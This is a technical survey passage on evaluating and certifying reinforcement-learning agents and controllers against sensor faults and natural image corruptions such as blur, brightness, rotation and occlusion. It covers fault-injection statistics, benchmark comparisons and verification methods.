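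| Injected error | Odds of collision, relative to clean runs | Change in closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 | −1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 | −1.85 m |
| Rotated positions | 2.52 | −1.72 m |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 | −1.60 m |
| Delay | 1.81 | −1.11 m |
| Misjudged distance | 1.46 (not significant) | −1.52 m |

The odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one. When collisions are this rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of collision rates. Each row averages over very different settings. For example, rotating positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while no leftward rotation had a significant effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

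The distances are less trustworthy. For permanent errors, each run had a 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50% chance of containing the error. Only about 18% of these runs therefore contained one, yet the average distance across all of them was 1.73 m shorter than in the clean runs. If the errors alone caused this, the affected runs would have been about 9.5 m shorter on average, which is more than the entire clean distance. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision odds look sounder because they rise with the probability of an error, reaching 8.53 times the clean odds at 50%. A better baseline would run the injection code with the error inactive.

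### How many episodes, and which average

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent episodes with a fault and never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If a controller completes 300 independent test episodes without failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. For n episodes without failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 episodes. If the simulator reproduces each run exactly, running 30 scenes ten times each still gives only 30 independent episodes and a bound of about 10%.

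The bound also applies only to the mix of faults and injection times that the tester sampled. DriveFI's 5,000 harmless injections give a bound of 0.06% for random injections of that kind, but they don't bound the harm from a fault at the worst moment.

Running the same seeds with and without the fault makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose 300 seeds produce 22 failures without the fault and 32 with it. If these were separate samples, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. But suppose that, of these seeds, 20 failed both times, 12 only with the fault and 2 only without it. If the fault had no effect, the 14 seeds whose results changed should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only 1.3% of the time.

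We can estimate the overall risk by multiplying each fault's frequency by the failure rate given that fault, then adding the results. The numbers below are invented, and each trip has at most one fault.

| Fault | Trips with this fault | Failure rate given the fault | Failures per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness change | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Wet lens | 5% | 0.4% | 200 |
| Late frames | 1% | 2% | 200 |
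| Slow drift | 1% | 0.5% | 50 |
| Frozen camera | 0.1% | 90% | 900 |

The agent succeeds on 99.2% of trips with a fault, but it fails nine times out of ten when the camera freezes, and frozen cameras cause 62% of all failures. Giving each fault equal weight lowers the average success rate to 81%, but an agent that failed 19% of the time under every fault would have the same average. A report should therefore give the success rate for each fault separately.

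Each fault also needs its own episodes. If a tester drew 300 faulty trips at these frequencies, fewer than two on average would have a frozen camera, and there is a 17% chance that none would. Common faults need the most episodes to reach a given bound. With 300 failure-free episodes for each fault, the bound is 10 failures per million trips for the frozen camera but 1,000 for the brightness change. Lowering the brightness bound to 10 would take 30,000 failure-free episodes.

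### Would removing the fault have changed the outcome?

When an agent fails with a blurred image, the blur may not be the cause. Failure attribution asks how much the risk would fall without it. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, define the benefit of removing corruption k as

Δₖ = r(c) − r(c without k),

where r(c) is the probability of failure with the set of corruptions c present, in the same scene and with the same instruction.

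In one study of vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output motions, OpenVLA failed in 85% of simulated episodes with altered lighting alone and in 96% with a changed camera view alone. For episodes with both corruptions, the researchers used their own model of failure risk to estimate that correcting the lighting would reduce the risk by 0.04, correcting the view by 0.19, and correcting both by 0.86. The measured reduction from correcting both was 0.85. Either corruption was usually enough to cause failure, so a tester who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much.

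In a simulator, a tester can measure Δₖ by rerunning the same seeds without the corruption. Failures are harder to repeat on a working robot, so Sobolewski and colleagues trained a model to estimate Δₖ from the current image and instruction. The model encodes the scene and each corruption as separate groups of numbers. To estimate the effect of removing a corruption, it sets that corruption's group to zero and predicts the risk again.

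On a real robot arm that had to put a cube in a bowl, the measured benefits were 0.96 for near-darkness, 0.56 for fog, 0.24 for blur and 0.04 for a distracting object. The model's estimates were within 0.03 of these. But with 25 episodes per condition, a measured failure rate near one half is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

Recognising a corruption is much easier than judging its effect. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 identified the corruptions with over 90% accuracy, but when several were present, their estimates of the benefit were off by about 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the trained model. Part of this gap may arise because the general models gave scores from 0 to 10, which Sobolewski and colleagues converted to risks. The trained model handles only corruptions it has seen with labels. Its targets were average failure rates for each condition, so its accuracy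 on individual episodes is unknown.

### How a test can mislead

Some test conditions are unsolvable. If an agent's only camera goes black, no policy can keep driving safely for long, so the failure reflects the choice of sensors. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses a rule-based expert that reads object positions directly from the simulator to check that new driving scenes are solvable. This check can reject solvable scenes. When Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine at the edge of a lane, such an expert hit it in all 36 runs, but a learned agent passed cleanly in 20 of 36.

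The check has a bigger weakness for sensor faults, because the expert does not use the camera and so its success cannot show that a corrupted image still contains enough information. A person who sees only the corrupted images, or an agent trained on that fault, would be a better check. Where continuing is unsafe, a controlled stop should count as correct. Bulat and colleagues average the rate of clean passes where the road is open and the rate of stops where it is blocked, so an agent that always stops scores 0.5 and one that always drives on scores at most 0.5.

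Ranking agents requires a range of severities, because a single severity cannot separate them if they all fail at it. In one *Fail2Drive* scene, a wall blocks the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. The scores of the four strongest learned agents fell from around 100 to 0, which exposes a serious weakness but doesn't show which agent copes best. For blur, a tester could report the width at which each agent's success rate drops below one half.

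Tuning an agent on the test corruptions inflates its results, because it can learn the particular pattern of the simulated fault and still fail on a real one. Driving agents already rely on such details. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from a roadworks scene but left the large warning sign, the score of an agent that received exact object positions fell from 100 to 0. They therefore forbid training on their test scenes. A builder should likewise hold out whole types of fault, and choose between versions of an agent without looking at their scores on those faults.

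A test run can also be invalid. Bulat and colleagues discarded one scene because its vending machine tipped over before any car arrived, and Yuan and Kurdahi reject tests in which traffic deadlocks or the fault never triggers. Logging every corrupted frame lets the tester catch runs in which the fault never triggered, which would otherwise count as successes.

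## Comparing certified, adversarially trained and standard agents under natural corruptions

Few researchers have compared robust and standard agents under the same natural corruptions. In the comparisons so far, whether training an agent against the worst small changes to its observations also helps it cope with ordinary changes depends on the corruption, its severity and the task. In one set of Atari tests, a slight brightening ruined a robust agent's performance and barely affected a standard agent's, while blur in one game had the opposite effect.

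### Six image changes in Atari games

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared a standard double DQN, a variant of DQN that corrects a tendency to overestimate returns, with two robust agents. These were SA-DDQN, which adds the SA-DQN penalty to a double DQN, and RADIAL. Korkmaz calls both "adversarially trained", but they belong with the certified-trained agents because RADIAL's loss uses interval bounds and she describes SA-DDQN as certified too.

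She altered every frame of a game in one of six ways:

- brightness and contrast: multiply each pixel by α and add β
- blur: replace each pixel with the median of the 3×3 or 5×5 block around it
- rotation by 1.4 to 5 degrees
- a shift of up to two pixels along each axis
- a change of perspective that moves the corners of the image by one to three pixels
- compression artefacts, which appear when software discards fine detail to save space, as JPEG does

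None of these changes depends on the agent's network, so they resemble faults more than attacks. To compare games with different scoring, Korkmaz computed a normalised impact,

I = (S_clean − S_changed) / (S_clean − S_min),

where S_clean and S_changed are the agent's scores without and with the change, and S_min is the lowest score in the game. An impact of 0 means no loss and 1 means total collapse. In Pong, an agent that falls from 21 to 0 has an impact of 0.5. Each reported figure is the mean of ten runs.

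The formula measures each agent against its own clean score, which can hide a difference in ability, so a builder needs the raw scores as well. If the minimum is 0, an agent that falls from 100 to 60 has an impact of 0.4, and one that falls from 50 to 40 has an impact of 0.2, even though the second agent scores lower both with and without the corruption.

When Korkmaz varied the brightness offset β from 3.1 to 20, the impact on the robust agent was close to 1, while the impact on the standard agent was negligible. Her other settings for β only make sense on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, so these offsets are about 1% to 8% of the full range, or 3 to 20 times the usual certified radius of 1/255. All of these images lie outside the certified ball, so the result does not contradict any certificate. But the ranking is the opposite of the one under attack, where standard DQNs collapse at 1/255. She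 also varied contrast, rotation and compression, and reports that the standard agent was more robust over a wide range of settings.

### Most of the three-way comparison cannot rank the agents

Korkmaz also tested all three agents under all six changes at one severity per game. The table gives the impacts.

| Image change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: standard | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: standard |
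|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.984 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Of the 36 impacts, 32 are above 0.95, so nearly every agent failed nearly every test. The small differences among these 32 have no practical meaning. For example, the standard agent's apparent advantage under compression in Pong (0.962 against 1.0) corresponds to an average score of −19.4 instead of −21.

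The severities explain this. Korkmaz took them from an earlier experiment on standard agents alone, where corruptions at those severities removed almost all of the agent's score in both games. In a third game, TimePilot, the standard agent's impacts were between 0.58 and 0.66, which would have left room for a robust agent to do better or worse, but the three-way table does not include that game.

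Blur in BankHeist is the clear exception. SA-DDQN kept almost its whole score while the standard agent lost almost all of its score, so standard training is not more robust in general. RADIAL lost about as much of its score as the standard agent, so we can't conclude from this result that certified training protects against blur. In Pong, SA-DDQN's advantage over the standard agent under blur could easily be due to chance, because its measured impact has a standard error of 0.123.

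For the brightness and contrast row, Korkmaz used β = 40 and α = 1.2 in BankHeist. The standard agent, which had hardly reacted to brightness offsets of up to 20, lost 97% of its score at this setting, while SA-DDQN lost 88%. The standard agent therefore has a wider safe range for brightness than SA-DDQN, but that range is still limited, and a tester who had tried only the stronger setting would have ranked SA-DDQN higher.

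### A second test in Pong and Freeway

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated four of these changes with a standard DQN and SA-DQN. They also tested DMBP, a defence that uses a diffusion model (a network that removes noise in steps) to reconstruct the current frame from recent ones before the policy acts. On unchanged images, the standard DQN scored 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

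| Image change | Pong: DQN | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: DMBP | Freeway: DQN | Freeway: SA-DQN | Freeway: DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

Here SA-DQN did better than the standard agent under brightness and contrast changes in both games, by a wide margin in Pong. It also did better under blur in Freeway, but worse under rotation and shift. Korkmaz's brightness result therefore does not hold in general, even for the same training method and similar games.

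These figures are less precise than they look. Most DQN and SA-DQN scores have a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that the simulator replayed the same episode each time. The two-point gaps in Freeway could disappear with different starting conditions, though the 32-point gap in Pong is less likely to.

DMBP scored highest under all four changes in both games, although its diffusion model was trained only on clean frames. Information from earlier frames helped more in these tests than a robust loss did. But when Sun and colleagues attacked DMBP with realistic false images, such as a street scene with the pedestrians removed, its score in a driving simulator fell to about half that of an undisturbed DQN. A frozen camera also delivers realistic images, so a good result under blur does not show that reconstruction would help with a stuck frame.

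### Spatial frequency and the opposite effects of brightness and blur

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low spatial frequencies are broad, smooth variations, and high ones are edges and fine texture. A uniform brightness offset changes only the zero frequency, which is the image's average value. Blur mostly removes high frequencies.

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, looked for the smallest image change that would alter an agent's action and measured how much of it lay at each frequency. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the smallest changes for SA-DDQN lay at lower frequencies than those for a standard double DQN. She concluded that robust training may move an agent's sensitivity towards low frequencies instead of removing it. In her 2023 paper, she uses this conclusion to explain why the robust agents failed under natural changes.

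Her search also found harmful changes smaller than 1/255, the radius for which SA-DDQN is certified. The certificates still hold, because they do not cover all of the agent's actions, and an attack can change the uncovered ones.

An example with two neighbouring pixels, a and b, shows how robust training could produce this shift. Suppose a network can base its decision on either their difference, a − b, which detects an edge, or their average, (a + b)/2.

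| Change to the image | Effect on the difference | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Worst errors of up to ε per pixel | changes by 2ε | changes by ε |
| Brightness offset β | none | changes by β |
| Blur that replaces both pixels with their average | falls to zero | none |

SA-DQN and RADIAL both penalise the effect in the first row, so training favours the average. A network that relies on averages loses little under blur but responds fully to a brightness offset. An offset of 20/255 is 20 times larger than any error in its training. If the network relies on differences instead, the offset has no effect, but blur removes its signal. Real networks combine thousands of such features, so this example shows a possible mechanism, not a measured one.

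Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) found supporting evidence in image classifiers. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, they report that adversarial training made classifiers more robust to high-frequency corruptions, including noise and many kinds of blur, but less robust to low-frequency corruptions, such as fog and reduced contrast. Training on images with added Gaussian noise had the same two effects. This suggests that the effects come from training on small pixel-by-pixel errors rather than from anything specific to provable bounds or reinforcement learning. But a classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next, so these results do not show how much return an agent would lose.

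For agents, frequency explains only some of the results. It fits the brightness sweep and SA-DDQN's resistance to blur in BankHeist. It doesn't fit RADIAL's collapse under the same blur, SA-DDQN's impact of 0.960 under compression (which also removes fine detail), or SA-DQN's good score under brightness and contrast in Pong. Shifts need another explanation, since moving an image by a pixel or two leaves the energy at each frequency nearly unchanged. Shifts still ruined every agent's performance in Korkmaz's three-way comparison, probably because these agents tie the right action to exact positions on the screen.

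### Single dead pixels

Korkmaz's 2021 paper also contains a test that resembles a dead pixel. She set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded

K(i, j) = Q(s, a⋆) − Q(s, a′),

where a⋆ is the agent's usual action in state s and a′ is the action it chooses with pixel (i, j) at zero. If the action stays the same, K is 0. Otherwise, K is the return that the agent itself expects to lose through its mistake.

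To see how widely the losses spread over the image, she divided the ℓ1 norm of all the K values (the sum of their sizes) by their ℓ2 norm. If n pixels matter equally and the rest do not matter at all, this ratio is √n. Squaring her ratios therefore gives a rough count of the pixels that matter, out of 7,056:

| Game | Standard double DQN | SA-DDQN |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
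| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |

A random dead pixel is thus less likely to be an important one for SA-DDQN, which favours robust training. But the count leaves out the size of the loss, so a fault in one of the few sensitive pixels could still do great harm. Korkmaz did not run whole episodes with a dead pixel. A builder could use such a map to choose which pixels to disable first in a closed-loop test.

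### A large benchmark with few sensor faults

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, uses a single software library to test 17 robust methods and 6 standard ones under 273 settings, mostly on simulated robots and vehicles. It is not about images. Returns are rescaled so that 0 typically corresponds to a random policy and 100 to a strong one. Robust methods led standard ones by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels of change and 5.1 points at the strongest, where both groups scored lower.

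This lead is almost no evidence of how the agents would handle sensor faults. It comes from 220 of the settings, which altered gravity, body dimensions, motor strength, friction, wind or the agent's actions but left the observations accurate.

The choice of baseline also inflates the lead. The 10.3 points compare robust methods with the average of all six standard methods, some of which are weak. Chen and colleagues also compared robust methods with the particular standard algorithm on which each one builds:

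| Type of robust method | Lead over the average standard method | Lead over its own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes how the agent learns | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Online, varies the simulated world | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Offline, changes how the agent learns | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline, alters the training data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 9.8 | 2.5 |

Online methods learn by acting in the simulator, and offline methods learn from a fixed set of recordings. The second column covers only methods with a matching base algorithm, of which there are one to three per row. In this fairer comparison, online methods keep at least part of their gain, while offline methods that alter data show none.

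A smaller experiment tested sensor errors on a simulated one-legged hopper. It corrupted the hopper's observations in five settings: three kinds of random noise and two attacks, with radii of 0.02 and 0.05. The adversarially trained method ATLA-SA-PPO did best on these. Its agent learns alongside a second network that perturbs the agent's observations and whose reward is the agent's loss. The method also uses a penalty like that of SA-DQN and a memory of the last 100 steps.

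This is the best evidence here that adversarial training helps against ordinary sensor errors, but it covers only noise and small attacks. No setting made a reading drop out or stick. The library can apply a constant sensor offset for a whole episode, but the reported tests do not include one. ATLA-SA-PPO had trained on perturbations of up to 0.075, so if the two test attacks use the same units, both were milder than those in its training.

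The results also do not show why ATLA-SA-PPO won. It trained for about 5 million steps, while the standard PPO agent trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues defend this by noting that the original ATLA work used the same budgets, but the comparison is still unequal. Memory is another possible cause, because an agent that sees 100 noisy readings can average out much of the noise without any adversarial training. Memory also complicates the attacks, because the method for computing them requires a network without memory, and the paper does not explain how it was adapted to ATLA-SA-PPO.

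The type of fault a method was designed for did not reliably predict which faults it handled best. ATLA-SA-PPO, designed to withstand wrong observations, was also the best online method when noise or offsets corrupted the actions. DR-SAC, which trains under varied gravity, body dimensions and motor strength, was best under changed physics and also when actions took effect late, although its training included no delays. A builder who needs protection from a particular fault therefore has to test the agent under that fault instead of relying on the label "observation-robust".

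### Late actions and a blurred robot camera

Delays did far more damage than one might expect from the sensor noise results. In another test on the hopper, Chen and colleagues delayed each action by one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds), and ATLA-SA-PPO and the strongest offline method lost about two-thirds of their score. A late action has much the same effect as a late observation because the robot is responding to an old state either way, and a hopping robot that does this soon falls over. On a simulated humanoid with delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds, the two policies with the highest returns stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes.

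The same library includes one test of a vision-language-action model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, which the researchers adapted to control two robot arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur cut its performance to 33% of normal. The strongest brightness change altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did but barely reduced performance. Under the strongest change in gravity, the model kept 95% of its normal performance.

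This is the opposite of Korkmaz's result for the robust Atari agent, and it resembles the difference detector in the two-pixel example. The model may depend on sharp edges to place a small battery, or its training images may already have varied in brightness. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it does not include a robust version of the model for comparison. The score also measures only how closely the arms follow a recorded demonstration, not whether the battery ends up in the mouse.

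### The comparison that is still missing

No experiment described here tests otherwise identical standard, adversarially trained and certified-trained agents on a range of realistic sensor faults. Newer robust agents are still tested mainly on noise and attacks. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports results for uniform noise and eight attacks. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) cites Korkmaz's finding, but its goal is a high return with and without attacks.

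*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, June 2026), a benchmark of 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, leaves the same gap. It includes no natural corruptions and leaves adversarial training and certified methods to future work. Its results show why a fair test needs runs without a fault. In a simulated driving task, attacks did not change one agent's return, but a defence that averaged the agent's last three observations cut it to about 54% of normal.

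The agents in past comparisons also differed in more than their training loss. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) notes that SA-DQN and RADIAL agents receive a single frame, while Atari agents usually receive four. A single frame shows a ball's position but not its direction. Oikarinen and colleagues found that a standard A3C agent did at least as well as SA-DQN under small attacks, which they attribute partly to A3C's slightly different network. A difference between two published agents may therefore be unrelated to robust training.

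A fair experiment would make the following choices.

| Choice | Fair version |
|---|---|
| Losses | standard, SA-DQN trained with attacks, SA-DQN trained with provable bounds, RADIAL |
| Network and input | the same layers and number of frames for every agent |
| Memory | each loss once with memory and once without |
| Training | equal numbers of steps, and five training runs per agent |
| Faults | brightness, blur, shift, occlusion, blank frames, frozen frames, late frames |
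| Severity | six levels, from harmless to ruinous for every agent |
| Results | raw scores with and without the fault, and the severity at which the score halves |

The separate training runs matter because two networks trained with the same loss can behave differently, and repeated episodes with one network do not show this variation. In four games, the design needs 4 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 160 trained agents. With 20 episodes for each fault and level, each agent plays 840 episodes, for a total of 134,400. Mohan and colleagues ran 115,200 episodes, though in simpler environments, so the testing is feasible, and training would take most of the compute.

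The experiment should also include a standard agent trained on some of the faults, because this is the obvious less demanding alternative. Its most important score is on the faults left out of its training. *REDACT* (2026), a study of walking robots with depth cameras, found that training on patches of missing depth readings improved performance under that fault but made the robot worse at handling stray readings. A different network design, trained without any corrupted images, outperformed a conventional network on corruptions that the conventional network had not been trained on.

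Comparing the two versions of SA-DQN would help to settle what causes the sensitivity to brightness. If only the version trained with provable bounds collapses, the bounds are the likely cause. If both collapse and the standard agent does not, the more likely cause is training on small pixel errors, as the results from image classifiers suggest.

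## Certifying a policy against rotation, brightness, blur and occlusion

Semantic transformations change the whole image according to a few parameters, such as rotation angle, brightness offset or blur width. A certificate for such a transformation bounds the policy's output over a range of parameter values. It needs to cover only the images those parameters can produce, rather than every image in a norm ball.

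### Changing the variable

Let g(x, κ) be the result of applying a transformation with parameter κ to an image x. For a fixed x, the policy's action scores for g(x, κ) depend only on κ. A semantic certificate proves that the highest-scoring action stays the same for every κ in a stated range.

Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness (0.6, 0.4, 0.25). A linear policy brakes while its action margin, the braking score minus the coasting score, is positive:

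m = 2x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.4x₃ = 0.5

If each pixel can change by up to ε, the worst error darkens the first pixel and brightens the other two. The margin then falls by (2 + 1.5 + 0.4)ε = 3.9ε, so the ℓ∞ certificate reaches 0.5/3.9 = 0.128. A uniform brightness shift β changes the margin by only (2 − 1.5 − 0.4)β = 0.1β. The certificate for β therefore reaches 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is 39 times as far.

The gain comes from weights of opposite sign, which cancel when all pixels shift together. If the weights were 2, 1.5 and 0.4 and the margin were still 0.5, uniform darkening would be the worst error, and both certificates would reach only 0.128. A change of variable tightens the proof, but it cannot help a policy that really is sensitive to brightness, like the robust Atari agents that failed after a slight brightening.

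A shift of 5 is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, and a camera cuts off values outside that scale. With the cut-off, the margin in the example stays positive under any brightening but reaches zero at a darkening of 0.6, when all three pixels are black. A certificate whose formula leaves out the cut-off would wrongly cover the black image.

### Occlusion by enumeration

Some transformations have a finite number of settings. A 10×10 patch of a known colour can occupy 75² = 5,625 positions in an 84×84 frame. If the policy is run on all of them and the action never changes, that proves no such patch can change the action for that frame.

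In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) checked image classifiers against occluding patches in less than 1.5 seconds per image. The largest patch that left the classification unchanged averaged about 11 pixels on a side for handwritten digits (MNIST), but only 3.3 for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and 2.7 for traffic signs. Checking combinations of patches soon requires a lot of computation, since two 10×10 patches have about 16 million joint positions.

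Enumeration also requires knowing the colour of whatever covers the lens, and mud has no fixed colour or texture. A verifier can instead check each position while letting every covered pixel take any value from 0 to 1. If dirt covers x₃ in the three-pixel example, the margin stays between 0.2 and 0.6, so the policy still brakes. If it covers x₁, the margin can be anything from −0.7 to 1.3, and the proof fails because the decision depends on that pixel.

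Some defences redesign the network to make such proofs easier. PatchGuard, for example, limits how much of the image each internal feature depends on, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. It then masks suspicious features. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) addresses the same problem with a type of convex bound that is usually tighter than a linear one but takes more computation.

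### Transformation layers and splitting

Angles and brightness offsets are continuous, so testing a grid of values proves nothing about the values in between. Semantify-NN, the method of Mohapatra and colleagues, writes the transformation as extra layers in front of the network. A change of brightness b and contrast c, including the cut-off, becomes

ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), with z = (1 + c)x + b.

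Any verifier built for norm balls can then run on the combined network, with b and c as its only inputs.

For changes in lightness on CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues compared this with converting the parameter range into a separate range for each pixel. On one network, the pixel ranges gave an average certified change of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The extra layers raised it to 0.047, and dividing the parameter range into parts raised it to 0.244. A grid search found misclassifications at an average change of 0.263, leaving little room for improvement.

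Splitting the range is essential for geometric changes. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a linear-relaxation verifier certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every weighted average of them. For a Pong ball that moves between two places, these averages include an image with two grey balls. If the policy chooses a different action for any of these averages, a single pass over the whole range must fail. Splitting the range into short intervals keeps the averages close to real transformed images.

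The effect on rotation was dramatic:

| Classifier | Certified angle, one pass | Certified angle, with splitting | Angle at which a grid search found errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.17° | 43.3° | 48.0° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008° | 10.7° | 30.8° |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.04° | 31.5° | 33.4° |

These figures are averages over test images. Mohapatra and colleagues also tested a digit classifier adversarially trained in an ℓ∞ ball. In one pass, the verifier certified it to 1.4°, compared with 0.6° for the same design with standard training. With splitting, the verifier certified the adversarially trained network to 45.5° and the standard one to 46.2°. The grid search found errors at 46.0° and 51.4°, respectively. In this case, training on pixel errors made the network easier to verify but slightly worse at handling rotation.

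### Tighter lines for each pixel

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present Super-DeepG, a current method for rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts. Its developers, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. For each pixel and each short interval of angles, the method works as follows:

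1. It computes the pixel's brightness at about ten angles and fits one straight line below these values and one above.
2. Between those angles the brightness could still cross a line, so the method bounds how fast the gap between them can change and moves the line outwards by a safety margin.
3. A verifier passes the lines through the network.

Suppose the gap changes by at most 0.5 per degree, and the method checks it at the centres of 250 equal parts of a 1° interval. Every angle is then within 0.002° of a checked one, so a margin of 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001 is enough.

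On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG certified 65 of 100 test images for rotations of up to 10° either way. The network classified 74 of the 100 correctly without rotation. Certification took about two seconds per image on a graphics processor. DeepG, the 2019 method that Super-DeepG builds on, certified the same share but took about 40 minutes per image on an ordinary processor. On TinyImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5° either way, with the range divided into 500 intervals of 0.02°.

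Splitting the rotation range into smaller intervals cannot make up for loose linear bounds. FGV, a faster method that bounds each operation in the rotation formula separately, never certified more than 23% of the CIFAR-10 images on the same network, even with intervals of two millionths of a degree. Cohen and colleagues have so far covered only classification, and they name object detection as the next step towards the runway task.

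### Smoothing over the parameters

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) extends randomized smoothing from pixel noise to transformation parameters. The smoothed network transforms the input many times with random parameters and averages the base network's outputs. For Gaussian brightness offsets, the certified bound has the same formula as the ℓ2 radius for pixel noise, but it limits the shift of each pixel rather than the ℓ2 norm of the whole change. With the numbers from the earlier smoothing example, the bound is 0.055. On an 84×84 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.055 would allow a uniform shift of only 0.055/84 ≈ 0.00065.

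The proof requires a resolvable transformation, meaning that applying it twice must equal applying it once with some other parameter. Brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3. Two Gaussian blurs make one wider blur, whose squared radius is the sum of their squared radii. The guarantee does not extend to an overexposed camera, because the brightness formula in *TSS* does not cap pixel values. Adding a cap would break resolvability, since an image brightened to pure white and then darkened comes out uniformly grey.

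Rotation is not resolvable either. Each rotation computes new pixels by interpolation, a weighted average of neighbouring old ones, so two turns of 15° give a slightly different image from one turn of 30°. Li and colleagues call such transformations differentially resolvable. To certify rotation, they rotate the image to many closely spaced angles, find a certified ℓ2 norm ball around each result, and prove that every angle in between produces an image inside one of these balls. The proof holds if the interpolation error M, the largest distance from any rotated image to the nearest sampled one, is smaller than the smallest certified radius.

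The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly across the whole range of a transformation. The figures come from this work, the first to certify semantic transformations on ImageNet, a large set of full-size photographs, and are now mainly of historical interest.

| Transformation | Range | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% |
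| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 82.4% | 61.4% |
| Gaussian blur | squared radius up to 16 (CIFAR-10) or 36 (ImageNet) | 63.6% | 51.6% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 58.8% | 26.4% |

Certified networks are not always more accurate under attack than ordinary ones. Li and colleagues also attacked their smoothed networks and ordinary ones by searching for the most harmful transformation parameters. For brightness on ImageNet, the smoothed network kept 70.4% accuracy and the ordinary one 18.4%. For scaling, the ordinary network did better, at 49.8% against 36.4%.

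Defocus blur and rotational blur do not fit the *TSS* scheme as easily. GSmooth, a 2022 method by Hao and colleagues, trains a second network to imitate such a transformation and smooths over the transformation's parameters, so the guarantee depends on how closely the imitation matches the real blur. CC-Cert, by Pautov and colleagues, bounds the probability that a transformation drawn at random from a stated distribution changes the answer, so a rare angle could still change it. Such a bound may be enough for faults that no attacker causes, provided that the faults that occur in use follow the stated distribution.

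### Certificates for blur work in one direction

A policy with discrete actions picks the action with the highest score, as a classifier does with labels, so all these proofs apply to a single decision. They are harder to use in operation than norm-ball certificates. A norm ball is symmetric, so a certificate around the delivered image also covers the true image if the error is within ε.

Blur has no such symmetry, so a certificate computed around a blurred image covers blurrier versions of it but not the sharp image a clean lens would have produced. Occlusion has the same problem, because covering more of the image doesn't restore what dirt already hides. Brightness shifts are reversible only if the camera has not clipped any pixel values. A builder therefore has to certify against blur and occlusion in advance, on clean images from the places where the agent will work, and the result covers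 only those images.

### From single images to a controller

A moving machine's camera captures images that nobody has certified in advance, so a method that verifies the controller in closed loop has to start from a set of states, bound all the images those states could produce, bound the resulting actions, and repeat this for the next set of states. No exact formula links the state of the world to a camera image, so each method replaces the camera with a model, and the proof holds for the images from that model.

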